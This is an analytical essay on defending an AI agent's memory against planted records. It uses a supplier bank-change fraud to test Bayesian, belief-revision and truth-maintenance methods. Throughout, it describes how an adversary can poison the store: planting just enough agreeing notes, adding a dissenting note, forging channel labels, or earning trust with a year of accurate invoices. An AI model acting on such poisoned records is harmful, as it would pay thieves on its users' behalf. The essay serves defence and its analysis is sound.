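As the prior probability h rises from 0 to 1, the probability of a claim given agreement first falls and then rises. Agreement on an unlikely claim is strong evidence because two guessers would rarely both pick it, while a likely claim needs less evidence to become probable. The turning point depends on ρ. At ρ = 0.1, agreement makes a claim with a prior of 0.1 33% probable and a claim with a prior of 0.3 45% probable. At ρ = 0.5, the less likely claim becomes the more probable one, at 93% against 89%. Any measure that gives these two agreements different scores therefore ranks them in the wrong order at one of these two values of ρ. The overlap measure avoids this error because it gives every complete agreement a score of 1, but for the same reason it cannot help an agent decide between them.

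In the same model, agreement also raises the probability that a given witness is reliable, from 10% to 17% when h and ρ are both 0.1. An agent that applied this calculation to the five notes would trust the mailbox more, even though the model assumes separate witnesses and the notes have one author.

These theorems leave some room for coherence as a rule of thumb. *On the Alleged Impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism* (Schupbach 2007) avoids Bovens and Hartmann's result by changing what "other things being equal" requires, and Huemer does so by also holding fixed the prior probability of each separate claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which the more coherent set was usually the more probable, on almost every coherence measure with independent support in the literature. That is useful when sources are honest, but an adversary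 can deliberately choose cases where the more coherent set is less probable.

### One adversary behind every report

Suppose there is a probability a that one adversary controls all n reports and makes them agree on the falsehood. Otherwise the sources are independent, as before. If H is true, an adversary in control would make the reports deny it, so n reports in its favour must come from honest sources. The chance of that is (1 − a)rⁿ. If H is false, either honest sources have all made the same mistake, with probability (1 − a)qⁿ, or the adversary is at work, with probability a. The likelihood ratio becomes

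(1 − a)rⁿ / ((1 − a)qⁿ + a)

With r = 0.9 and q = 0.1, it takes these values:

| Reports in agreement | Independent for certain | a = 0.01 | a = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 81 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 | 729 | 66 | 663 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 64 | 3,280 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 58 | 5,368 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 35 | 3,486 |

The ratio cannot exceed (1 − a)/a, which is 99 when a is 0.01, because its numerator is never more than 1 − a and its denominator is never less than a. The first two or three reports make coincidence an unlikely explanation. Once qⁿ is much smaller than a, the adversary is the main rival explanation, and more reports from the same place do nothing to rule it out.

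The ratio later falls because honest sources sometimes miss a true change. Ten honest sources with r = 0.9 will all report a true change only 35% of the time, whereas the adversary always produces all ten reports. After the first few reports, each further one multiplies the ratio by about 0.9. By the forty-fourth, the ratio is below 1, so unanimous support for H is evidence against it. If honest sources never missed a true change, the ratio would climb towards the ceiling without falling.

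If an adversary is less likely, agreement can raise the claim's probability higher, but the number of reports that maximizes it barely changes. When a falls a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, the best number of reports goes from three to five.

A second channel helps far more, provided that the same adversary cannot control both. Six reports through one channel with a = 0.01 have a ratio of 53, while three reports through each of two such channels have a ratio of about 4,300 if the risks of capture are independent.

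In April the registry entry contradicts the notes, and the same method can be used to combine them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 supplier in 100 has recently changed banks, that the registry still lists the old account for 30% of those, and that it lists the right account for 99% of the others. The five notes multiply the odds of B by 58, and the registry entry multiplies them by 0.3. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, the agent ends with a probability of about 15% that the supplier uses B. An agent that counted the notes as five independent reports would have been almost certain of B.

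Even when every reporter is honest, there can be a limit to how much agreement raises the probability of a claim. Condorcet's jury theorem implies that the probability that a majority of independent, competent jurors is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. But real jurors all hear the same evidence, and Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that the probability of a correct majority then approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Depending on the standard of proof, even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The same limit would apply if a company had a hundred copies of its agent read the five notes and vote.

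### Unanimity as a warning

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, studied a closely related problem, in which a rare hidden failure affects every measurement at once. Their simplest case is a Roman pot that may come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time, but 1% of pots come from makers who added the element it detects, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. Each positive result up to the fifth makes a British origin more likely. Further positive results make it increasingly likely that the element was added, and the probability of a British origin falls back towards 50%.

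They then applied the model to police identity parades. They used estimates from an earlier experiment, in which a witness had a 52% chance of picking out a guilty suspect and about a 13% chance of picking out an innocent one. They also assumed that a parade is occasionally so badly run that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect regardless of guilt. If this happens in 1% of parades, the probability of guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. If it happens in one parade in ten thousand, the probability peaks at five unanimous witnesses and is lower with ten than with three. The 1% and 90% figures are assumptions, though they suspect that failure rates below 1% are too optimistic.

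An ancient rule of Jewish law fits this reasoning. The Sanhedrin, a court with 23 judges for most capital crimes, acquitted any defendant whom every judge found guilty. Gunn and colleagues calculate that a unanimous court could be weaker evidence of guilt than a divided one. They add that the judges talked to one another, so the exact numbers are probably wrong.

The failures in these examples are symmetric. Witnesses at a bad parade pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty, so knowing that the parade was bad leaves the agent at 50%, where it started. But if an adversary only promotes falsehoods, knowing that the adversary was in control would show that H is false. The ratio in the table therefore eventually drops below 1, while the ratio for the pot or the parade settles at 1.

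In the last example from Gunn and colleagues, further agreement stops raising confidence but does not lower it. Cryptographic programs often check that a number is prime with the Rabin-Miller test, which always passes a prime and passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time. After k rounds a composite should survive with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ, so programmers repeat the test until the risk is below 2⁻¹²⁸. But a cosmic ray can flip one bit of the program and make it accept every composite number. Using Google's data on memory errors, Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of such a flip at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month. More rounds cannot bring the total risk below that figure, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the target. They propose using memory that detects and corrects its own errors. Like a second channel for the agent, this addresses a shared cause of failure that repetition cannot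 remove.

### Where a value for a could come from

The most direct source is the channel's history. A company can check past notices of changed bank details by another route and count the forgeries. The share of notices that are forged is usually much larger than a, the chance that an adversary controls the mailbox. Suppose 1 supplier in 100 changes banks in a given quarter, and an adversary controls 1 mailbox in 300. The ceiling on the ratio is 299, but because genuine changes are also rare, the odds of a real change rise only from 1:99 to about 3:1. About one notice in four would then be forged, the same rate supposed earlier in connection with BonJour's demon.

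If the company has checked 300 cases and found no captured mailbox, it can say with 95% confidence only that a is below about 1%. To show that a is below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 clean cases, and any fraud it missed would count as clean. Security tests can estimate the chance that an attack works once someone tries it, but the company needs another source to estimate how often people will try.

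A defender with little data can also calculate how small a must be for the notes to justify payment. If paying a thief costs a hundred times as much as delaying a payment, the agent should want odds of roughly 100 to 1 before it pays B. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, it needs a likelihood ratio of 9,900. No number of notes through the mailbox can provide that unless a is below about 1 in 10,000. Few companies could show this for an ordinary mailbox, so it is sensible to confirm the change through another channel, even without an exact value for a.

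### When the adversary knows the rule

Gunn and colleagues recommend that a decision rule that sets a minimum level of agreement also set a maximum. An adversary, unlike cosmic rays, can adapt to such a rule. If the agent uses the formula with a = 0.01, the adversary's best plan is to plant only three notes, which gives the maximum ratio of 66.

An adversary who understood the formula would do even better to plant one note against H, saying that the supplier still uses A. The formula assumes that an adversary always produces complete agreement, so a single report against H would convince the agent that its sources are honest. Nine reports for H and one against would have a ratio of 9⁸, about 43 million, compared with 35 for ten in favour.

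The agent can protect itself by assuming that an adversary imitates honest sources exactly, including their mistakes. Let p be the chance that honest sources would produce the particular mix of reports if H were true, and p′ the chance if H were false. The ratio is then

(1 − a)p / ((1 − a)p′ + ap)

This still stays below (1 − a)/a for every possible mix. With the same numbers as before, it is 87 for three unanimous reports and just under 99 for ten. It no longer falls as unanimous reports are added, because perfect agreement no longer reveals the adversary.

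Statisticians have a related method for data that may depart from the assumed model. The censored probability ratio test in Huber's *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (1965) limits how far any single observation can move the result, and Huber proved that it is the most robust test in a worst-case sense. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests* (2024) extends this work to tests that remain valid no matter when data collection stops, which matters if the adversary decides how many notes to send. But limiting each note separately is not enough when an adversary may control the whole mailbox. If each of five notes independently had a 1% chance of being planted, all five would be planted once in ten billion cases. If an adversary controls their shared mailbox 1% of the time, all five can be planted once in a hundred cases. The agent should therefore limit the channel's total contribution.

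A known rule can also change the value of a. If agents pay out on three matching emails, sending them becomes profitable, and more people will try to take over mailboxes. If a rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the ceiling drops from 99 to 9, and the original formula, with r and q unchanged, never gives more than 6.7. An estimate of a from before the agent went into service may be badly out of date soon afterwards.

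An agent that is willing to act on the mailbox alone will be cheated whenever a competent adversary controls it. Even an accurate value of *a* measures only how often that happens on average across many mailboxes. In the supplier case the adversary already controls the mailbox, so a low average will not protect the April payment.

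## What the logic of belief revision guarantees

An agent that has no estimate of *a*, the chance that an adversary controls the mailbox, still has to decide what to keep when a new record arrives. Belief revision is the branch of logic that studies such decisions, and it doesn't require probabilities. Its dominant theory is the AGM model, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who set it out in *On the logic of theory change* (1985).

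### Belief sets and three ways to change them

AGM represents an agent's beliefs by a belief set K, a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences, written K = Cn(K). No real agent has worked out all the consequences of its notes. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore took K to be what someone is committed to believing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains.

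Expansion adds a sentence p and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). If K already contains ¬p ("not p"), the expanded set is inconsistent, and in classical logic it then contains every sentence whatever. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p along with enough other sentences that p no longer follows from the rest. Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever it must to stay consistent. Logicians usually define it by the Levi identity,

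K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

so the agent first makes room for p and then adds it.

AGM lays down postulates that any rational revision must satisfy, but it does not specify exactly which sentences a revision should remove. The postulate names below come from *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* (Thielscher and Son, 2026), and the form of vacuity comes from *Belief Revision in a Nutshell* (2024).

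| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The agent believes the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | Revision adds nothing beyond p, the old beliefs and their consequences. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K + p ⊆ K * p | If p does not contradict K, the agent gives nothing up. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K * p | Only a self-contradictory input can make the beliefs inconsistent. |
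| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K * p = K * q | Wording makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K * (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K * p) + q | Learning p and q together yields no more than learning p and then adding q. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K * p, then (K * p) + q ⊆ K * (p ∧ q) | If q fits the beliefs held after learning p, learning both together yields no less. |

### Why the five notes go straight in

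Suppose p does not contradict K. By inclusion, the revised set contains no more than K + p, and by vacuity it contains no less. So K * p = K + p, and the agent simply adds the new sentence.

Let K be what the agent believes at the end of January, with a date on each claim, and let n₁ to n₅ be the contents of the March notes, which can all be true together with K. Since K does not contain ¬n₁, the agent adds n₁. The enlarged set does not contain ¬n₂, so the agent adds n₂ as well, and after five steps

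K * n₁ * n₂ * n₃ * n₄ * n₅ = Cn(K ∪ {n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅})

The same argument applies to any number of notes in any order, as long as they are jointly consistent with K. The agent now falsely believes that the supplier uses B, and its beliefs are consistent, as the theory guarantees.

The success postulate alone is enough to put B into the belief set. Vacuity adds that the agent gives nothing up, so it never consults any ranking it keeps for settling conflicts. If K includes an assumption that account details stay fixed, the first note contradicts K and the agent has to drop something, perhaps that assumption, but success still requires it to accept B.

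Repeating a note can sway a majority check, but it has no effect in AGM, because a belief set can't contain the same sentence twice. However, the adversary doesn't need repetition, because a single note is enough.

AGM is a theory of rational change, so none of this refutes it. An agent can follow every postulate and still pay a thief because of a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts AGM with learning theory, which studies methods for arriving at true beliefs, and says that in belief revision "the focus is on consistency rather than truthfulness".

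### When the newest report wins

In April the registry lookup returns A. If the agent takes this to mean that the supplier uses A now, that claim contradicts its belief in B. Following the Levi identity, the agent gives up enough beliefs for the rest to be consistent with the claim, then adds the claim, so it pays the right account.

Suppose a sixth note arrives an hour before the payment, saying that the registry is out of date and the supplier still uses B. Success applies to this note as it did to the lookup, so the agent returns to B. When notes conflict, the agent always believes the latest one. Fermé's *Revising the AGM Postulates* names success as the revision postulate that has attracted the most criticism.

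Engineers can use the rule by making the agent check the registry immediately before every payment, so that the registry's entry is always the latest input. This works only if the lookup enters the belief set as a fact about the account. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, points out that AGM records the content of a report, p, and leaves out the fact that someone reported p. An agent could instead take "the registry lists A" as its input. If it already believes, from the mailbox, that registries run months behind, this input contradicts none of its beliefs. The agent adds it, keeps B and pays the adversary, even though the registry lookup came last. The postulates don't specify which of the two inputs to use.

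### What survives a correction

Suppose the lookup does enter as a fact and no sixth note follows. The agent believes A again, but it may still hold other planted claims. The original postulates say little about repeated revision, so Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more in 1997. One of them says that if q contradicts p, then

(K * p) * q = K * q

In words, once the agent learns q, it believes exactly what it would have believed if it had never heard p. If the logic includes the rule that a supplier uses only one account at a time, every note asserting B contradicts the registry's report of A. Applying the postulate to those notes one at a time then removes them all, however many there are. The adversary can benefit equally, because a sixth note asserting B would remove the registry's report in the same way.

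Suppose, however, that a note doesn't mention the account but gives an accomplice's telephone number as the supplier's. Thielscher and Son list a further standard postulate, independence: if K * q does not contain ¬p, then (K * p) * q contains p. Learning that the account is A gives the agent no reason to deny the accomplice's number, so independence requires the agent to keep it.

An adversary does better to send the account and the telephone number as separate claims. If the agent had taken them in as one joint claim, the registry's report would have contradicted the whole claim, and the agent would have lost both parts.

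Withdrawing a false claim can also leave behind a conditional that later restores it. AGM contraction satisfies a postulate called recovery, K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, which says that removing a sentence and then adding it back restores every old belief. Suppose that in June the company discovers the fraud, and the agent gives up the belief that the supplier has changed its account. Recovery then requires the agent to keep the belief "if the supplier has changed its account, it now uses B". In September the supplier really does change banks and writes that new details will follow by post. When the agent adds the true claim that the account has changed, it again concludes that the supplier uses B.

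The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a similar example about Cleopatra. A reader learns from a book that she had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. If the reader later learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra had a child, recovery restores the beliefs in both the son and the daughter. A belief base avoids this because it contains only the sentences that the agent holds in their own right, without all their consequences. Once the agent deletes "the supplier now uses B" from its base, no conditional remains that could restore it. Truth maintenance systems record justifications, which are another way to find the beliefs that depended on a discredited source.

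### When the established belief wins

An agent could instead drop the success postulate and reject any input that contradicts what it already believes. In the supplier case this can be worse. The March notes contradict nothing, so the agent accepts them. The April lookup is the one true report, but it contradicts B, so the agent rejects it and keeps the planted cluster.

Engineers might try to prevent this by adding, in January, a fixed assumption that accounts never change. The agent would then refuse all five notes, but it would also refuse an honest supplier's notice of a change, even one the registry confirms. The table shows which account the agent believes is correct after each event.

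| Rule | After the five notes | After the April lookup | After a sixth note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest report wins | B | A | B |
| Established belief wins | B | B | B |
| Established belief wins, and accounts never change | A | A | A |

Semi-revision lies between these rules. The agent accepts a conflicting input only if the input has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts. With a belief base, the agent can add the new sentence first and then delete sentences until the contradiction is gone. Suppose each of the five notes implies B. After the lookup, the agent can restore consistency by deleting either the one registry record or all five notes. If it prefers to delete as little as possible, it deletes the registry record. Repetition could not affect a belief set, but here it helps the adversary, because each extra note is one more sentence the agent would have to delete to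 keep the record. The agent could instead keep only the beliefs that both repairs keep. It would then have no view about the account, which stops the theft but lets anyone who can write to the mailbox block a payment.

### Entrenchment and protected beliefs

Peter Gärdenfors proposed that an agent should rank its beliefs by epistemic entrenchment and give up the least entrenched first. He based the ranking on how useful a belief is in inquiry, so a law of nature should normally outlast a single observation. This criterion is dangerous for a memory store because a planted generalisation that explains many cases, such as "Registries run months behind", could outrank the lookup.

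In AGM revision, entrenchment determines which old beliefs to give up, but not whether to accept the new one, so it does not stop the last writer's claim from replacing earlier beliefs. The theory also does not supply the entrenchment ranking. Almeida and Casals (2026) observe in *From Doyle to AGM* that AGM gives limited guidance on how to obtain such preferences from users, data or experts, and that exact revision is computationally intractable in the worst case.

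A designer could rank each claim by the channel it came through, with the registry above the mailbox. The standard postulates suit this fairly well. A conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its least entrenched part, so a long story gains no rank from its length. A consequence must be at least as entrenched as whatever implies it, but five notes implying B do not raise it above the mailbox's rank. The adversary then has to change the ranking itself, which some later theories might allow. In Eduardo Fermé and Hans Rott's revision by comparison, an input can require the agent to accept one sentence with at least the plausibility of another. If the mailbox could send such inputs, the adversary could use them to request the same standing as the registry. Other operators raise a sentence's plausibility a little without making it a belief, so the agent accepts it more readily later. An adversary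 with unlimited notes could use these operators repeatedly to raise a claim's plausibility over time.

Makinson's screened revision protects some beliefs absolutely. The designer chooses a set X of potential core beliefs. The agent revises by p only if p is consistent with X ∩ K, the members of X that it currently believes, and it never removes any of these members. An adversary can still influence which members of X the agent believes, and therefore which beliefs are protected.

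Suppose the designer protects the rule that every supplier uses the account listed for it in the registry, together with every statement about what the registry lists on a given date. The March notes contradict neither the rule nor the January listing, so the agent accepts that the supplier uses B from February on. Combined with the rule, this implies that the registry lists B in April. The agent believes this conclusion, and because it is a statement about what the registry lists on a given date, it joins the protected core. When the real lookup returns A, the screen rejects it because it contradicts what the agent inferred.

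The design works if the core admits only listings that the lookup tool wrote. The lookup then adds A, and the agent drops B and rejects the sixth note. But X now depends on each record's channel, and the adversary can defeat it by forging the channel label. An honest supplier also has to wait until the registry is updated.

### Filtering by content and by source

*Credibility limited revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) studies five constructions in which the agent may refuse an input. The basic idea is to choose a set C of credible sentences. If p belongs to C, the agent revises by p in the ordinary way; otherwise it changes nothing. Whoever defines C fixes the ranking of trust, and the adversary cannot edit C if it stays outside the store. However, membership in C depends on a sentence's content and not its source, so the agent treats "the supplier uses B" the same way whether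 it comes from a forger or an honest supplier. Defining C as whatever lies close to the agent's current beliefs would be weaker still, since an adversary could move those beliefs in small steps and C would move with them.

Selective revision, which Fermé and Hansson introduced in 1999, lets the agent accept part of an input. A function f weakens p to something that p implies, and the agent then revises by the weaker sentence:

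K ∘ p = K * f(p)

The result depends on f, which the designer supplies. Booth and Hunter (2018), in *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision*, note that Fermé and Hansson's f always leaves p unchanged when p is consistent with K, so the agent still accepts all five notes in full. Booth and Hunter ask why an agent should accept what an untrusted source reports "just because it happens to be consistent with our current beliefs".

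Their own trust-sensitive revision makes f depend on the source. For each source, the agent divides the possible states of the world into groups. It trusts the source to distinguish between groups, but not between states in the same group. In their example, a doctor tells a patient that he has a throat infection and that the jewel in his necklace is not a diamond. The patient believes the first statement and ignores the second. The agent takes every group that contains a state in which the report is true, pools the states in those groups, and adopts the most plausible ones. If all states are in one group, the source can never change the agent's beliefs. If each state has its own group, the method reduces to ordinary AGM revision.

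Suppose the agent trusts the mailbox about whether an invoice is due, but not about which account to pay. One group contains "due, account A" and "due, account B", and the other contains the two states in which nothing is due. The agent then receives a note that an invoice is due and payable to B. It accepts only that one of the two "due" states holds. If it already believed the account was A and had no view on whether an invoice was due, it finds "due, account A" more plausible. It therefore learns that it owes money but still believes the account is A, however many such notes it receives.

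The definition guarantees that the agent keeps every belief it had whenever the pool contains at least one state the agent already considers possible. A false report that meets this condition cannot displace A. It can add beliefs only on matters where the agent trusts the source, or beliefs that follow from these and what the agent already holds.

If the pool contains no such state, the agent must fall back on its ranking of the states it thought were false. Suppose it believes that an invoice is due, and that if a supplier withdrew an invoice, the most likely reason would be a change of bank. A mailbox note withdrawing the invoice could then lead the agent to B without mentioning an account.

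Booth and Hunter prove that their method is open to a subtler manipulation. Suppose a lamp takes two batteries, one yours and one your adversary's. It shines brightly if both work, dimly if only one works, and not at all if neither does. You believe that your own battery works, and you trust the adversary to see how bright the lamp is. If the adversary reports only that its battery works, you should not believe it, because it may have seen a dim light, which doesn't show whose battery works. If it reports that both batteries work, it is claiming to have seen a bright light, so you believe it. By making the larger claim, the adversary gets you to accept one you would have rejected on its own. Booth and Hunter find this neither surprising nor undesirable, since trusting someone to draw a distinction means accepting what follows from it. But for a designer, it means that adding a second claim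 can help a lie get past the filter.

They also sketch degrees of trust. For each source, a distance between two states measures how far the agent trusts that source to tell them apart. When sources conflict, the agent raises a threshold, ignoring distances at or below it, until the reports no longer contradict each other. Suppose the registry reports A and the mailbox reports B, and the distance between A and B is 3 for the registry and 1 for the mailbox. At a threshold of 1, the mailbox's report weakens to "A or B" while the registry's is still "A", so the agent believes A regardless of the number of notes.

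Where the groups and distances come from therefore matters. In the formal model, the agent's grouping for a source may depend on what the agent currently believes, so planted beliefs about the mailbox could change how far the agent trusts the mailbox. *A System for Updating Trust and Performing Belief Revision* (Hunter and Tadey, 2023) describes a tool that adjusts trust in a source according to the accuracy of its past reports. This is a sensible way to learn which honest sources are reliable, but an adversary could send accurate invoices for a year to gain enough trust for the agent to accept one false account number. Groups that engineers fix outside the store are safer against this attack, but they don't adjust when a source has genuinely improved.

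### Merging reports that someone wants to rig

All these methods take reports one at a time. Belief merging instead combines several sets of beliefs, or bases, at once into a single base. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2007), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, asked when a participant can gain by misreporting. In their running example, three friends merge their summer holiday wishes. Marie would accept any of three plans. By concealing one of them, she gets a result that contains only plans she would accept, which she would not have got by answering honestly.

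To define this, they use a satisfaction index i(K, M), a number that measures how well the merged base M suits a participant whose true base is K. Write Δ(E, K) for the result of merging the other participants' bases E with K, under fixed constraints. A merging rule is strategy-proof for i if there are no constraints, no E, no K and no false base K′ for which

i(K, Δ(E, K′)) > i(K, Δ(E, K))

Three main indexes compare the merged base with K. The weak index is 1 if the merged base is consistent with K and 0 otherwise. The strong index is 1 if the merged base implies K and 0 otherwise. The probabilistic index is the share of situations allowed by the merged base that K also allows.

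One of their theorems concerns rules based on the drastic distance, which is 0 between identical situations and 1 between any two different ones. Such a rule measures how far each situation is from each base, combines those distances with an aggregation function such as the sum or the maximum, and keeps the situations with the lowest combined distance. By the theorem, every such rule is strategy-proof for all three indexes, whatever the aggregation function, the number of bases or the constraints.

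With the sum, such a rule keeps the situations that agree with the most bases. If the agent treats the five notes and the April lookup as six bases, B wins five to one, which is consistent with the theorem. Strategy-proofness means that no participant can get a better result by misreporting its base, which may consist of beliefs or goals. The adversary wants the agent to accept B and reports B, so it isn't misreporting. The theorem therefore doesn't protect the agent from a participant that reports its real goal but is wrong about the world.

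The rule also gives every base equal weight, whoever wrote it. If the agent first combines everything from the mailbox into one base, the vote is one to one and the merged result is "A or B". Five bases written by one author amount to a coalition that is easy to coordinate. Everaere and colleagues leave manipulation by coalitions for later work, and expect strategy-proofness to be very hard to achieve in that case.

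They relate their results to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on voting, which concerns rules that choose one alternative from every participant's full ranking. If there are at least three alternatives and each of them can win, a strategy-proof rule must be dictatorial, meaning that one participant always gets an outcome it ranks at least as high as any other. A company might reasonably give the registry that role in deciding where payments go, even though a dictator is unwelcome in an election. But the company would need a reason to choose the registry other than the registry's agreement with the stored notes, and anyone who took over the registry would control every payment.

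## Tracking the reasons for beliefs with truth maintenance

An agent that ranks the registry above the mailbox can tell which claim to give up when the two conflict, but not which of its other beliefs also came from the mailbox. A truth maintenance system stores the reasons for each belief, so when a reason no longer holds, the program can find everything that depended on it.

### Nodes, reasons and retraction

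Jon Doyle published the best-known early system in 1979, and Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, gives a simplified formal account of it. The program stores nodes, which stand for pieces of information, and reasons, which have the form

(I, O, c)

A reason makes the program believe node c if the program believes every node in the inlist I and no node in the outlist O. Believed nodes are "in" and all others are "out". An out node may still be true, but the program currently has no good reason to believe it. If both lists are empty, c is a premise, which the program believes unconditionally.

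The outlist allows the agent to make assumptions that it can drop later. In the supplier case it could store two reasons:

({}, {mailbox compromised}, mailbox honest)

({note arrived, mailbox honest}, {}, supplier uses B)

The agent then believes B until it has a reason to think that the mailbox is compromised. If the company discovers the fraud in June, "mailbox honest" goes out, and B goes out with it. The accomplice's telephone number also goes out if the agent recorded the mailbox as its reason for believing it. The independence postulate, which logicians later added to the AGM postulates to cover repeated revision, would have required the agent to keep the number. The agent keeps any belief that has another good reason, such as the postal address in the March notes if the user's January invoice gives the same one.

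Doyle calls a state legal if it satisfies every reason and every node that is in has a non-circular argument, meaning a finite sequence of steps in which each step uses only nodes that appear earlier. Some sets of reasons have several legal states. For example, an agent whose reasons are "A, unless I believe B" and "B, unless I believe A" can legally believe either A or B. Doyle designed the program to pick a state close to the current one, although it only approximates this, so the agent will tend to keep whichever of the two it believed first.

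### Notes that vouch for one another

An adversary could write notes that cite one another: the bank's letter is genuine because the supplier has moved, the supplier has moved because the revised invoice shows B, and the invoice is correct because it matches the bank's letter. Each note has a reason, and the set would probably get a high coherence score, but Doyle's program marks none of them as believed because the reasons are circular.

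Suppose that every reason for a note in the ring has another note from the ring in its inlist. If any of these notes were in, it would have a non-circular argument, and some note from the ring would appear first in that argument. But the reason for that first note requires another note from the ring to appear before it, which is impossible. So none of the notes can be in, whatever the size of the ring.

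A single accepted premise defeats this protection. If the agent accepts that the bank's letter is genuine, it will believe the invoice and then the move, which gives it a second reason to believe the letter. It would come to believe a ring of a thousand notes in the same way. The adversary doesn't need a ring if the agent treats every incoming note as a premise. If the agent later withdraws the premise, it stops believing all the notes in the ring, because they cannot support one another on their own, whereas an agent that kept beliefs because they fit together might well keep them.

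The name "truth maintenance" overstates what the program does. Doyle (1983), in *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance*, prefers "reason maintenance" and says that the program "does not maintain consistency of beliefs in any important sense". It has no access to what the nodes mean, so when the April lookup returns A, the program detects no conflict with B unless someone has marked a node such as "two accounts in use at once" as a contradiction.

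Once such a node comes in, a procedure called dependency-directed backtracking traces the arguments for it back to their assumptions and defeats one of those assumptions. Suppose the agent assumes both that the mailbox is honest and that the registry is up to date. The five notes all rest on the assumption that the mailbox is honest, so their number gives B no advantage, but the procedure could defeat either assumption. It never removes premises. If engineers enter "the registry is up to date" as a premise, the procedure can defeat only the assumption about the mailbox, and the agent pays A. If they enter the mailbox's honesty as a premise too, the program leaves the contradiction among its current beliefs.

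### Labelling claims with assumptions

Doyle's program holds one set of beliefs at a time, which makes it awkward to compare what follows from trusting the mailbox with what follows from trusting the registry. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a system that tracks both at once. De Kleer had worked on programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that each component works, predicts the measurements, and treats a measurement that contradicts a prediction as a sign that at least one component the prediction relied on is faulty. Channels can take the place of components here, but an attacker can coordinate compromised channels to hide the fault, which doesn't happen with broken components.

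In de Kleer's system, an environment is a set of assumptions. A claim holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions and the recorded justifications. An environment that leads to a contradiction is a "nogood". Every claim has a label that lists the smallest consistent environments in which it holds. To label a conclusion that needs two claims, the program combines each environment in one claim's label with each environment in the other's. It then discards any combination that contains a nogood or a smaller combination.

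Circular justifications alone again cannot support a belief. If the only justification for *a* is *b*, and the only justification for *b* is *a*, both labels are empty. If *a* then gains an environment, *b* inherits it, but passing it back to *a* changes nothing, so the process stops.

For the supplier, each channel's honesty is treated as an assumption. A channel counts as honest only if everything it delivered was true as of its stated date, so a registry that is months behind counts as dishonest even though nobody meant harm. The labels are as follows.

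| Claim | Environments in its label | Fewest channels that meet every environment |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier used A in January | {user}, {registry} | 2 |
| The supplier has used B since February | {mailbox} | 1 |
| The supplier uses A in April | {registry} | 1 |

All five March notes produce the same environment, {mailbox}. A label lists each environment only once, so fifty more notes like them wouldn't change it. The user's January invoice supports A in April only if the agent also assumes that accounts stay the same, which is false whenever a supplier changes accounts. Because the supplier uses one account at a time, {mailbox, registry} is a nogood, meaning that at least one of those channels has delivered something false.

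When the company discovers the fraud in June, it can declare {mailbox} a nogood. The program then goes through every label and deletes the environments that include the mailbox. True records that came only through the mailbox, such as genuine invoices, also lose their support, so the company would have to confirm them again.

### A test that tolerates f dishonest channels

Labels make it possible to prove an integrity guarantee. A set of channels meets an environment if they have at least one channel in common. Suppose that:

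1. at most f channels are dishonest;
2. the derivations are sound, meaning that a claim is true whenever the assumptions in one of its environments are all true;
3. every set of channels that meets all of the claim's environments has more than f members.

Then the claim is true. To prove it, let D be the set of dishonest channels. D has at most f members, so by the third condition some environment E of the claim contains no channel from D. Every channel in E is therefore honest, and by the second condition the claim is true.

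With f = 1, the test accepts that the supplier used A in January, because a single dishonest channel could not have produced both records. It does not accept B. It also does not accept that the supplier used A in April, because the lookup came through one channel and the registry could be the one that is wrong.

The agent can settle the matter by telephoning the supplier. If it takes the number from the user's January invoice and the supplier confirms A, the label for A in April becomes {registry}, {telephone, user}. No single channel appears in both environments, so the agent can pay A. If it takes the number from one of the March notes, an accomplice will answer and confirm B. That call produces the environment {telephone, mailbox}, which the program discards because {mailbox} alone already supports B. The accomplice's confirmation therefore adds no support for B, as long as the agent recorded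 where it got the number.

A true update can also pass the test. If the supplier really has moved and the user confirms B without relying on the same emails, the label for B becomes {mailbox}, {user}, and the test accepts B with f = 1. The out-of-date registry then counts as the one dishonest channel.

Counting environments would be a poor substitute for this test, because several environments can depend on the same source. Suppose a bank's letter, a registry extract and a call transcript all support B, but the agent received all three through one document service. B then has three environments, {bank, service}, {registry, service} and {telephone, service}, but whoever controls the service can forge all the evidence.

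Planted generalisations also get labels. "Registries run months behind" arrived by email, so any conclusion that uses it depends on the mailbox. However many such rules the adversary supplies, they cannot produce an environment that excludes the mailbox.

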